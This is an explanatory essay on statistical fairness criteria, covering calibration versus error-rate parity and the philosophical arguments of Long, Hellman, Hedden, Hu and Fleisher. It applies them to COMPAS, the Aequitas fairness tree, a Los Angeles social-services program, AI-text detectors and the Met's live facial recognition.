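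The debate also anticipated the impossibility proofs. Long quotes another 1976 paper, in which John Hunter and Frank Schmidt found that two definitions roughly equivalent to calibration and equal FPRs "almost invariably conflict".

### Equal chances for people who are alike

The usual argument for conditioning on the outcome is that people who did the same thing should face the same chance of a burden or benefit. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari generalize this in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, calling a decision rule unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different prospects under it. Guilt is the feature that justifies a fraud investigation, so innocent people in both groups should be equally likely to face one. Under the second screen, an innocent person's chance of being investigated is 64% in Group 1 and 10% in Group 2.

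The principle leads to separation only when Y is the feature that justifies the treatment. That is plausible for fraud, which has already happened, but less so for bail, because a defendant who will commit a crime next month has not yet done anything to deserve jail for it.

Long argues that the principle gets its appeal from cases in which nobody has to predict anything. Suppose the organizer of a caving trip has to exclude anyone over six feet tall. Fifty men and 100 women are short enough, but 30 of them have to stay behind because the trip is full. If the organizer knows everyone's height, the fair solution is a lottery that gives each of the 150 a 20% chance of exclusion. (Long gives the chance as 25%, but 30/150 is 20%.) The lottery gives short men and short women the same FPR.

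An organizer who has to guess people's heights from their stride length can't hold this lottery, because nobody knows who should be in it. To equalize the FPRs, the organizer would have to exclude some women while admitting men who are just as likely to be too tall.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects an official to apply separation one person at a time. It is a weaker reply when an agency learns the true outcomes later, because the agency can then see which innocent people its mistakes harmed and decide whether to keep using the same rule.

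### Belief and action

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that predictive parity, Northpointe's measure, is poorly suited to measuring fairness. She reasons that if a score predicts equally well in every group, officials know what to believe about a person with that score, but fairness usually concerns how officials treat people.

It would be easy to assume that Hellman defends FPR parity instead, but she defends parity in the *ratio* of false positives to false negatives. A difference in this ratio can show that an algorithm errs on the side of suspicion for one group and on the side of leniency for another. Hellman sometimes describes it as a ratio of errors and sometimes as a ratio of error rates. As with "treatment equality", the two can give different verdicts, but COMPAS fails either way:

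| | False positives / false negatives | FPR / FNR |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| COMPAS, white defendants | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Neither version is equivalent to separation. If a screen's FPR and FNR were both 10% in one group and both 40% in the other, the ratio of the two rates would be 1 in each group, but innocent people in the second group would be four times as likely to be investigated.

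Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the algorithm is compounding an earlier injustice, but she doesn't claim that they are unfair in themselves. Her main remedy is to make predictions more accurate, if necessary by letting the algorithm use race to determine which other facts it uses. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones. She argues that US law allows more of this use of race than developers assume.

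Her argument is weakest where it separates belief from action. A judge who wrongly believes that two defendants are equally dangerous will probably treat them alike, so a score that misleads the judge about one group can directly cause unfair treatment.

### Grouping people by their real risk

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) lists the philosopher David Gray Grant, along with Hellman, as having tried to restore the standing of error-rate criteria. Grant's revised version of equalized odds conditions on whether defendants really met the standard for detention when the court made its decision, whereas the usual version conditions on what they later did.

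If the standard is a disposition, such as being dangerous, the relevant fact is the defendant's objective chance of offending. Suppose a court wants to jail only people with more than a 50% chance. An ordinary audit counts a defendant with a 90% chance who happens not to offend as a false positive, but Grant's version counts that person as correctly classified. Differences that come purely from luck, or from one group having more borderline cases, therefore no longer count as unfair.

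Grant's version of the FPR is harder to audit because nobody can observe a defendant's objective chance of offending. An auditor with rearrest records could calculate the standard FPR exactly but would have to estimate Grant's version with another model, which might have the same biases as the one being audited. Grant's criterion can still conflict with calibration. If race predicts risk after accounting for all other available evidence, a score must use race to be calibrated.

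### A label that means the same for everyone

Northpointe made a practical argument for conditioning on the decision, which is that an official sees the label but not the outcome. Long adds a moral argument, which is that a label with different meanings for different groups creates a hidden double standard. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, and a judge who doesn't know this jails everyone with an 8. A white defendant with that score then has a 20% chance of being jailed unnecessarily, and a Black defendant 40%. The effect is the same as using accurate scores but jailing white defendants at 8 and Black defendants at 6.

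The unfairness depends on the judge not knowing what the scores mean for each group. A judge who knew could correct for the difference, if the law allowed it.

Long's case against FPR equality relies on a grading example. A teacher has two sections of 30 students. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and 20% of the Bs the teacher gives are mistakes.

| | Deserve an A | Deserve a B | Bs given | Mistaken Bs | FPR |
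|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2/20 = 10% |
| Section 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4/10 = 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A but got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as a deserving student in Section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because a B was just as likely to be a mistake there. Long argues that if a difference gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, nobody can complain about it, so it isn't unfair.

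In a second version, the teacher is harsher on Section 1 and gives it 12 Bs, 3 of them mistaken. The FPR is still much lower in Section 1, at 15%, but Long thinks Filbert should now prefer Section 2, where the teacher's standard is more lenient.

Filbert has a good answer. The 20% is the chance that a B is mistaken, which matters to someone who already has a B. His complaint was about the chance that someone who deserves an A will get a B. A student who knew only that their paper deserved an A would choose Section 1. Long can deny this only by assuming that the same paper would get the same grade in either section, which would mean the good papers in Section 2 were harder to judge. If that is true, being in Section 2 did Filbert no harm. But neither the FPRs nor the reliability of the Bs can show whether it is true.

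The example also satisfies only half of sufficiency. In Section 1, 2 of the teacher's 20 As were mistaken (10%), while in Section 2, 4 of 10 were (40%). To lower the Section 2 rate to 10% while keeping Bs wrong 20% of the time, the teacher would have to give that section about 24 Bs. Its FPR would then rise to about 49%, which would strengthen Filbert's complaint.

Long's other main argument is that requiring equal FPRs sometimes has absurd results. If a government used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, Black defendants would have the higher FPR at a common threshold. Equalizing the rates would then mean making it harder for them to get the money.

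The example shows that equal FPRs don't always help a disadvantaged group. But a false positive here is someone outside the target group who gets money, which is hardly a burden. Anyone who cares about equal treatment for people with the same outcome would look first at the FNR, the share of the target group that didn't get money.

Long also claims that when an agency applies one threshold to a calibrated score, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher FPR. This is true of a yes-or-no label that satisfies sufficiency, unless its flags are never wrong, but not of scores in general. In the earlier example, Group B had a higher FPR than Group A despite its lower base rate. Equalizing FPRs therefore doesn't always mean being more lenient to the group with the higher base rate.

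### Coins and rooms

The best-known argument for giving calibration special status is in Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He lists eleven criteria that might be necessary for fairness and looks for a perfectly fair predictor that violates them.

Everyone in a population gets a weighted coin at random, and each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A second random draw assigns each person to Room A or Room B. To predict whose coins will land heads, a predictor uses the number on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It doesn't use the room assignments, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

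Suppose that the draws have the following result, and that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

| Room | Label | People | Heads | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 12 | 9 | Heads |
| A | 0.125 | 8 | 1 | Tails |
| B | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | Heads |
| B | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | Tails |

Ten of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. In Room A, people who got heads have an average score of (9 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.125) / 10, or 0.69. In Room B, the same calculation gives 0.52. Every other measure on Hedden's list except calibration differs too:

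| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| NPV | 87.5% | 60% |
| FPR / FNR | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads / actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The predictor makes more mistakes in Room B because the coins there have chances of heads closer to 50%. Calibration within groups holds because each score equals the share of people with that score who got heads. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten criteria is necessary for fairness, even when base rates are equal.

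The example supports sufficiency less than it may appear to, because the yes-or-no predictions fail PPV and NPV parity as well as FPR and FNR parity. Calibration of the score is the only criterion the example doesn't count against. Hedden acknowledges that this is not a positive argument for calibration, and offers a separate one, similar to Long's. If a score indicated different probabilities in different groups, using it would seem to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

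Calibration can also require a predictor to use group membership. In another version of the example, the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in Room A land heads 10% of the time and those in Room B 30%. A predictor that ignored the rooms could not be calibrated for both. If fairness can't require both calibration and blindness to groups, Hedden would rather drop the blindness requirement.

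One might object that the coin predictor can't be unfair because nothing is at stake in its predictions. Hedden answers that the example could include payoffs, and that beliefs may be morally wrong in themselves. In 1995 a woman at a Washington club mistook the Black historian John Hope Franklin for a member of staff and asked him to fetch her coat. Some philosophers think her belief would have been objectionable even if she had not acted on it. If they are right, Hellman's distinction between belief and action also matters less than she suggests.

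### People are not coins

Hedden admits that his rooms are very unlike races or sexes. Nobody has oppressed the people in Room B, and being in a room doesn't affect how a coin lands. Real groups with equal base rates would probably have more similar risks than the two rooms do. But he argues that a single possible case is enough to show a criterion isn't necessary for fairness.

That is correct, but if someone divided these 40 people at random into two rooms of 20, the chance of exactly this arrangement would be about 1 in 138 billion. Random groups of any size usually have similar mixtures of risks, and all of Hedden's measures would be nearly equal across large random groups. A large gap between real groups therefore suggests that something other than chance has sorted people, though it doesn't show whether the predictor is at fault. Hedden accepts that violating the other criteria may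 be evidence of unfairness.

Viganò and colleagues give another reply, which Fleisher describes and tries to answer in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*. They point out that the predictor reads each person's chances directly from a label, whereas real systems judge one person using data about others. They think separation applies only to the second kind of prediction. Fleisher responds with a new example in which a factory makes coins in batches, every coin in a batch has the same bias, and the labels come from past tosses of other coins in the batch. The predictor now judges each coin by data about others, but the rates in the two rooms can still differ.

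This only partly answers Viganò and colleagues. Coins from one batch are identical, so data about some of them predict the rest very well. But two defendants with the same age and criminal record may have very different chances of offending, and one group's members may be harder to judge from such facts than another's. Hedden's coin example leaves out this source of unfairness.

Under Grant's version of equalized odds, a prediction is correct if it matches whether the person's coin is more likely than not to land heads. By that standard, the predictor classifies all 40 people in the two rooms correctly, so the revised criterion is compatible with Hedden's view that the predictor is fair.

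### Is calibration necessary for fairness?

Several philosophers think that Hedden should have eliminated calibration too. Michele Loi and Christoph Heitz argued in 2022 that violating calibration is wrongful discrimination only in some cases, so an example in which fairness requires calibration doesn't establish a general rule. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary hiring we don't regard a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias, and sees no good reason to judge algorithms differently.

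Fleisher gives an example in which a city has to decide which houses to treat for lead paint. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead in their homes, treatment is cheap, and missing a contaminated house could poison a child, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. The score is not calibrated across groups, because a house that scores 10 is more likely to have lead if its owner is Black than if its owner is white, but nobody has a reasonable complaint.

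A defender of calibration could reply that the 10 is an instruction to treat the house rather than an estimate of risk, so nobody is misled. This answers the objection to requiring calibration for risk estimates, but not the objection to requiring PPV parity for decisions, because the city treats every house and the share of treated houses with lead still differs between the groups.

Another approach is to weaken calibration enough to avoid its conflict with separation. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) proposes a criterion called Spanning, which every calibrated score satisfies and which can hold alongside equalized odds even in non-trivial cases. But a score can satisfy Spanning without being calibrated, so Spanning doesn't guarantee that a given score indicates the same risk in every group.

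### One score, many groups

Hu challenges the idea that calibration makes scores "mean the same thing". Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated in some of them and not in others. Her example concerns people with a risk score of 8. The table shows what share of each subgroup has the predicted outcome, assuming that the eight subgroups are the same size:

| People with a score of 8 | Male | Female | Both sexes |
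|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Everyone | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined, but not by sex. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her risk is 80% if we judge her as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we judge her as a woman, and 70% if we use race, age and sex together. Calibration doesn't determine which figure is right.

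To work out the probability that something is true of one person, we have to choose a group to compare them with, and different groups give different probabilities. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Hu argues that anyone who infers the meaning of Emily's score from calibration by race has assumed, without argument, that race is the right basis for choosing that group.

Calibrating a score within more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every possible group. If some people who score 8 have the predicted outcome and others don't, those who have it form a group in which the score is too low. Hu adds that if we had a general method for finding the right group for each person, we could use it to calculate their risk directly and would no longer need calibration to interpret the score.

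In the example, an 8 indicates the same average risk among Black people as among white people. The formal definition requires only this, and a defender could limit the claim to it. But among women with an 8, race still tells us something about risk, which is 70% for Black women and 65% for white women. Hu thinks equal averages are little comfort to a person whose score is wrong.

Hu's objection doesn't favor separation, because error rates are group averages too. The FPR among Black defendants was 45%, but an older Black defendant with no record who didn't reoffend had a much smaller chance of being labeled higher-risk. Hu says the problem affects every attempt to draw conclusions about individuals from group statistics. She leaves open whether calibration might matter for some other reason, and accepts that her argument may not persuade people who use it as a diagnostic.

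### Treating the criteria as evidence

Fleisher proposes that we treat the criteria as evidence about fairness instead of asking which one defines it. In his view, violating a criterion is evidence of unfairness and satisfying it is evidence of fairness, but other facts can outweigh or cancel either. He compares the criteria to fingerprints on a murder weapon, which are evidence even though a murderer may have worn gloves and a stolen knife may have an innocent person's fingerprints on it.

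Treating the criteria as evidence about fairness explains why counterexamples are easy to find and why people still use the criteria. It also makes the impossibility proofs less troubling, since pieces of evidence often conflict. To use a criterion, Fleisher says, we should first consider which moral principles apply and what we know about the situation, then work out what results a fair system would produce and compare them with the actual results. For example, if borrowers use a credit score to judge what they can afford, a fair score should be equally informative for every group. When base rates differ, we should then expect the FPRs to differ too, so a difference in FPRs is not evidence of unfairness.

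Fleisher, by contrast, thinks that COMPAS's unequal FPRs are strong enough evidence of unfairness to outweigh its calibration, because they concern who goes to jail unnecessarily. But the data show how COMPAS labelled people, not whom judges detained. His own reasoning about credit scores also suggests that even a fair tool would have had unequal FPRs in Broward County, where the base rates differed.

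His case is stronger if the evidence concerns the whole justice system, as he sometimes says it does. He attributes the difference in rearrest rates to unjust social conditions and expects that in a just society a fair score would satisfy both criteria. Equal base rates alone would not ensure this, as Hedden's two-room example shows. The groups would also need similar distributions of risk.

If the criteria are treated as evidence of a problem, satisfying them does not necessarily fix the problem. A court could equalize the FPRs by giving white defendants higher risk scores, but this would not help any Black defendants. Fleisher calls this "news management" because it removes the evidence of a problem without addressing the cause. Changing the algorithm does sometimes address the cause. For example, if biased training data have made a score misleading for one group, recalibrating it may correct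 the mistake.

The account's main weakness is that it leaves a lot to judgment. Two auditors who disagree about what a fair system would produce could interpret the same gap in opposite ways, and Fleisher offers no way to measure how much a gap of a given size should count.

### Whether statistical comparison is the right frame

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) objects on more basic grounds, arguing that fairness belongs to a whole system of decision-making, including the institution, its staff and the people it makes decisions about. Asking whether an algorithm's statistics make it fair is therefore "effectively a category error".

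Narayanan asks us to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. People could still debate whether a state should jail people for crimes they have not committed, or use scores that defendants can't easily challenge. Neither family of rates bears on these questions. Narayanan prefers studies like one by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detaining them.

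Narayanan also gives hiring software as an example. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent researchers test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested one tool that rates video interviews, digitally adding a bookshelf behind the applicant raised the score considerably. A tool that chose applicants at random would have equal TPRs and equal FPRs across groups, like the judge who rolls a die, so it could pass an audit of error rates. Employers also use these tools mostly for low-paid jobs, so poorer applicants are more likely to face them, and an audit that compares groups within one system would not detect this.

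Narayanan also doubts that scholars should decide how much disparity is acceptable. A 2016 investigation found that the areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery took in more than twice as large a share of white residents as of Black residents. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost. Narayanan argues that democratic politics should determine how far a company should go to offset the effects of past segregation.

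The rates are still worth calculating, though these are good reasons not to treat parity as proof that a system is just. Narayanan himself credits public scrutiny with several improvements, including Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, which he coauthored, treats equal error rates as a meaningful measure. It says that auditors should use such measures to detect possible discrimination in the wider system, and that developers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy.

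## Choosing a metric, reporting it and checking someone else's claim

An auditor who computes every rate first and picks one afterward can usually find a rate that supports the conclusion they wanted. Northpointe rejected error rates as a test of COMPAS, for example, but cited them for a California county where they happened to match. It's safer to work in a fixed order:

1. Name the decision, and list who bears the cost of each kind of mistake.
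2. Write the question as "of those who ..., what share ...?"
3. Check that the data can answer it.
4. Compute both families of rates for every group, with margins of error.
5. If the families disagree, work out how much of the disagreement the base rates explain.
6. Publish the four counts for each group and the denominator of every rate.

The first step matters because the terms "false positive" and "false negative" don't show which error does harm. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) evaluates a system that warns advisors about struggling students. A "positive" there is a student who succeeds, so a false positive is a struggling student who was predicted to succeed and whom advisors may never contact. A false negative is a successful student who was flagged as struggling and takes up an advising slot. Someone who had learned that false negatives are the harmful error in programs that help people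 would compare the wrong rate. Asking what share of the students who struggled were predicted to succeed avoids this mistake.

For the third step, DSSG's *Welcome to Aequitas*, the documentation for an open-source audit toolkit, lists the data needed to audit errors. These data include the actual outcome for everyone in the population, flagged or not, so an agency with selective labels can't run the full audit.

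Margins of error matter most for small groups. *Bias and Fairness*, a worked example for the same toolkit, reports that COMPAS rated Native Americans as higher risk more often than any other racial group, at 67%. But the data include only 18 Native Americans, so the margin of error is about 22 points either way. The 59% for Black defendants is well inside that range. The notebook does warn that very small groups have large standard errors, and it shows how to leave such groups out of the charts.

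To carry out the fifth step, the auditor can apply one group's TPR and FPR to the other group's base rate and compare the resulting PPV with the actual PPV. In the exercise test for heart disease, for example, the difference in base rates accounted for 32 points of the 56-point gap in PPV between men and women, and the other 24 points needed another explanation.

### What the Aequitas fairness tree settles

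Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) report in *Aequitas* that they tested their toolkit with data scientists and policymakers before releasing it. Both groups complained that it had too many metrics and no guidance on which ones fitted a real problem, so the team designed a "fairness tree" with policymakers. The City of Amsterdam prints the whole tree in *The Fairness Handbook* (2022).

Users first decide whether they care about who gets selected or about who suffers from mistakes. Those who choose selection end up comparing either selection rates or the number of people selected from each group, and neither comparison uses the outcome. Those who choose mistakes then decide whether they trust the recorded outcomes. If they don't, the tree leads to counterfactual fairness, which concerns whether a decision would change if the person's age or sex, for example, were different. (This is a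 different idea from counterfactual separation, which replaces the outcome and not the person's traits.)

Users who trust the outcomes decide whether the intervention is punitive (it could hurt people) or assistive (it will help them). If it is assistive, they also decide whether it can reach most people in need or only a small fraction. Finally, they decide for whom errors matter most.

| Intervention | Whose errors matter most | Rate | Conditions on |
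|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive | Everyone in the group | False positives / group size | Neither |
| Punitive | People who receive the intervention | FDR | Decision |
| Punitive | People who did not warrant it | FPR | Outcome |
| Assistive, reaches most | Everyone in the group | False negatives / group size | Neither |
| Assistive, reaches most | People who receive no help | FOR | Decision |
| Assistive, reaches most | People in need | FNR | Outcome |
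| Assistive, reaches few | (No further choice) | TPR | Outcome |

Whether a program is punitive or assistive determines which error to count, but not which family of metrics to use. An agency that punishes people should worry about false positives, and it can divide them by the number of people it punished or by the number who were innocent. The last step of the tree makes this choice explicit but leaves it to the user, who has to decide whose errors matter most. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about the same question. The tree determines the family only for assistive programs that reach few of the people in need.

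In their own audit of COMPAS, Saleiro and colleagues used a metric from each family. They classified bail as punitive, decided that both the FPR and the FDR mattered, and passed any group whose rate was between 80% and 125% of a reference group's. Between Black and white defendants, COMPAS passed on the FDR and failed on the FPR. Between men and women, it passed on the FPR but failed on the FDR, which was 1.34 times as high for women as for men. Women are rearrested less often than men, so at a similar FPR, a larger share of the women it flags are not rearrested.

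*Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), which adapts the tree to audits of language models, also keeps one rate from each family on each branch. It recommends the FPR and FDR for punitive uses and the FNR and FOR for assistive ones. Keeping one rate from each family is probably the best way to use the tree when nobody has a strong argument for choosing one family over the other.

Whether the outcomes can be trusted deserves more attention than the handbook gives it. Amsterdam advises that the labels in most datasets can generally be trusted, but the city admitted that the labels for its own Smart Check model were open to subjective interpretation.

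Whether an intervention is punitive or assistive can also depend on whose point of view is taken. In *Determining Fairness Goals when Designing AI Systems*, Ghani, Rodolfa and Cheng (2023) fill in a grid of need against intervention separately for each person affected. In their example of diabetes screening, a patient who needs screening and doesn't get it is harmed, while one who gets it unnecessarily is roughly unaffected. For the administrator, unnecessary screening wastes money. The patient would therefore choose the FNR and the administrator the FPR.

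Ghani and colleagues describe the Fairness Tree as a starting point for a conversation, not as "the answer". In *What is the Fairness Tree?*, Cheng advises users who can't decide at a fork to follow each branch to its end and then rank the two metrics. In *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) propose a rival tool, the Fairness Compass, which also documents the reasons for each choice. An auditor can record those reasons with either tool, and anyone who later disputes the audit will want to see them.

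### A program with 150 places

The tree's developers changed their minds about one program. The Los Angeles city attorney's office wanted to prepare social services for people who repeatedly returned to the criminal justice system, and had the staff to do so for about 150 of them. A model chose them from more than 400,000 people. Saleiro and colleagues classified the program as assistive, rejected the FNR because the program was so small, and compared FORs instead. They reported a disparity, with FORs of 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people.

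*Case Study* (2020), a later account of the program, rejects FOR parity as "not meaningful" at this scale and uses the TPR, which conditions on the true outcome instead of the decision. The counts show that the later choice is right. Of 415,614 people, 18,374 had a new case or jail booking within six months, a base rate of 4.42%. The model's list of 150 contained 109 of them, which left an FOR of 4.40%. If all 150 had been correct, the FOR would have been 4.39%.

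The lowest possible FOR is (p − s) / (1 − s), where p is the base rate, s is the selection rate and s ≤ p. When s is tiny, the FOR is almost equal to the base rate whatever the model does. The disparity in the 2018 audit was therefore a difference in how often the two groups came back, and a perfect model would have had almost the same disparity. By contrast, the same paper describes an HIV clinic that could help 10% of its patients, where about 10% of appointments had no follow-up. A perfect model there could have brought the FOR close to zero, so comparing FORs could reveal something about the model.

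The TPR is small in the Los Angeles program too, but the model can change it. It was 0.81% for the group with the highest rate and 0.66% for white people, a ratio of about 0.8. The FNRs were 99.19% and 99.34%, a ratio of almost 1. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) gives the same reason for preferring the TPR when resources are limited.

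Hispanic people had a lower TPR than Black or white people. To bring every group's TPR close to 0.81%, the office would have had to expand the list from 150 people to 218. The other option was to keep 150 places and set a separate threshold for each group. The list would then have included more Hispanic people but fewer Black people than the original.

Choosing a family of metrics didn't settle whether the city wanted parity at all. The developers also offered it a version that deliberately made the TPRs unequal, in proportion to how often each group came back, which would have needed 228 places. If the help works equally well for everyone, equal TPRs reduce each group's return rate by the same proportion, so the relative gap between groups remains. Under the same assumption, the unequal version would gradually close that gap.

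### Reporting the result

Readers can't tell from a rate's name alone what an auditor calculated. *The Fairness Handbook*, for example, uses the name "Positive Predictive Value" for the selection rate, which is the number of people flagged divided by the number of people in the group. Readers can notice the mistake only because Amsterdam printed the formula as well as the name.

Auditors should also report the threshold. Chouldechova found that COMPAS had approximate PPV parity at cut-offs of 4 or higher, but unequal error rates across the range of cut-offs.

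Sentences that include the counts are longer than a percentage but much harder to misread. For Group 2 under the first screen, an auditor could write:

- Of 800 innocent people, the screen flagged 160 (20%, with a margin of 3 points).
- Of 320 people the screen flagged, 160 were innocent (50%, with a margin of 5 points).

Some experimental evidence suggests that this helps. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false positive rate of 5%, then asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard how likely a person who tests positive is to have the disease. The answer is about 2%, since roughly 50 healthy people test positive for each ill person. Only 11 of the 60 got it right, and the most common answer was 95%, which is the share of healthy people who test negative. In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich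 Hoffrage gave students similar problems, and the students reasoned correctly on 16% of those stated in percentages and 46% of those stated in whole-number counts.

These experiments concern one group at a time, while a fairness audit also compares groups. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) describes a study in which researchers used hiring examples to explain fairness definitions to people without technical training. They tested participants' comprehension and compared the scores with how participants felt about each definition. An agency that consults the public about metrics should test comprehension in the same way. Otherwise it can't tell whether someone who rejects FPR parity has understood it or confused it with FDR parity.

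People who understand the options may still not want a single metric. In *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of credit decisions, 26 participants chose metrics for whichever personal features they thought important, and only six used the same metric or combination for every feature. An auditor who asks people for a single metric may be forcing a choice they wouldn't make themselves.

### Detectors of AI-written text

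Schools use software to detect AI-written essays. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. People had written all of them. The detectors made almost no mistakes on the American essays, but on average they labeled 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written.

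The 61% is an FPR. The essays were all human-written, so every flag was wrong, and any detector that flagged an essay, however good, would have had a PPV of zero. The test can't show how often a flag would be correct in a classroom where some students use AI.

The result also depends on what counts as a decision. The seven detectors unanimously flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, so a teacher who acted only when all seven agreed would have had an FPR of 20% on these essays. At least one detector flagged 89 of them, so a teacher who kept trying detectors until one flagged the essay would have had an FPR of 98%. The 18 essays had unusually low *perplexity*, meaning that a language model could easily predict their wording. Liang and colleagues suggest that detectors may penalize writers with a limited range of expression.

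Detectors and language models have changed since 2023, so the 61% isn't a good estimate for a product a school might buy now. The school would need that product's FPR, measured on writers like its own students.

A teacher with a flagged essay needs the PPV. Suppose that students hand in 1,000 essays, that AI wrote 100 of them, and that the detector has a TPR of 90%:

| FPR | AI-written and flagged | Human-written and flagged | PPV |
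|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 20% | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 61% | 90 | 549 | 14% |

In the first row, the seller could truthfully advertise that the detector clears 95% of honest students. The teacher would still be wrong to treat a flag as 95% certain to be right, because a third of the flagged essays are honest work.

The PPV depends heavily on the 10% base rate, which teachers usually have to guess. With an FPR of 5%, the PPV would be 49% if AI wrote 5% of essays and 89% if it wrote 30%. Sellers can't settle this with a better laboratory test, because they test detectors on essays whose origin they already know. This is sampling by outcome, which lets them measure the TPR and FPR but not the PPV in a particular school.

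Now suppose the FPR is 5% for native speakers and 20% for non-native speakers. If AI wrote 10% of the native speakers' essays and 31% of the others', the PPV would be 67% in both groups. The teacher could trust a flag equally in both, but an honest non-native speaker would be four times as likely to be flagged as an honest native speaker. A school deciding whether to use the detector should therefore compare FPRs, even though its teachers need the PPV to interpret a flag.

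### Face recognition on London's streets

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses cameras to compare the faces of people walking past with a watchlist. The Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* reports 962 arrests from its use between September 2024 and September 2025. The system produced ten false alerts, eight of them about Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. None led to an arrest, and officers didn't stop four of the ten people. The cameras scanned more than three million faces.

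The same false alerts have produced three very different percentages:

| Measure | Figure | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per face scanned | 0.0003% | How likely a passer-by is to set off a false alert |
| False alerts per alert | 0.56% | How far an officer should trust an alert |
| Black people's share of false alerts | 80% | Who the affected people were |

The first figure is almost exactly the FPR, because very few passers-by are on the watchlist. It counts faces, so a commuter who passes the cameras ten times counts ten times. It would be tiny even if most alerts were wrong, provided that alerts were rare.

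The second figure is the FDR, from 2025 deployment records that the South West Londoner cites. It is more than a thousand times as high as the first but still very low, so an officer has good reason to believe that an alert has matched the right person. The same records give an FDR of 87.5% for 2020. Seven false alerts out of eight would give that percentage, so readers need the counts to interpret it.

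Neither figure measures how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognized. The Met can't calculate the TPR from its alerts, but could estimate it by adding volunteers to a watchlist and having them walk past the cameras.

The FDR also depends on what counts as a correct alert. In *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners*, Big Brother Watch objects that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. The same alerts have an FDR of about one in 180 if Y = 1 means that the person is on the watchlist, and of more than half, on the group's account, if it means that the person is wanted for arrest.

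We can't tell from the 80% alone whether the system makes more mistakes about Black people, because that depends on how many of the scanned faces were Black. The table shows what the ten alerts would imply for different values of that number, assuming three million faces were scanned in total. The last column gives the chance that at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people if the FPR were the same for everyone.

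| Black share of faces scanned | False alerts per million Black faces | Per million other faces | Chance of eight or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.3 | 0.8 | 0.008% |
| 40% | 6.7 | 1.1 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.3 | 1.3 | 5.5% |
| 80% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68% |

The BBC reports that the Met considers the imbalance not statistically significant. By the usual 5% standard, the difference in FPR would be non-significant only if roughly half or more of the scanned faces were Black. If the share were 20%, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, even with only ten alerts. The calculation assumes that the false alerts were independent, which would be wrong if, for example, one person had caused several.

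The Met attributes demographic imbalances in its watchlist alerts to where it deploys the cameras, according to the South West Londoner. Deployment could explain part of the 80%, but it would explain all of it only if 80% of the scanned faces were Black. The Met's explanation also doesn't answer the claim in the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) that the technology disproportionately affects Black and brown communities. If the Met scans those communities more often, their residents will get more false alerts per person even if the FPR per face is the same for everyone.

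A fair test of the system's accuracy therefore needs either the number of faces scanned in each group or a controlled trial with many known faces. The OECD's *Metropolitan Police's Use of Live Facial Recognition Sparks Bias and Rights Concerns* (2025) records that an expert rejected the Met's claim that a study had shown its use of the technology was unbiased. The low number of false alerts in London can't settle that dispute, because most of them could still involve one group.

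### What New York City's audit rule measures

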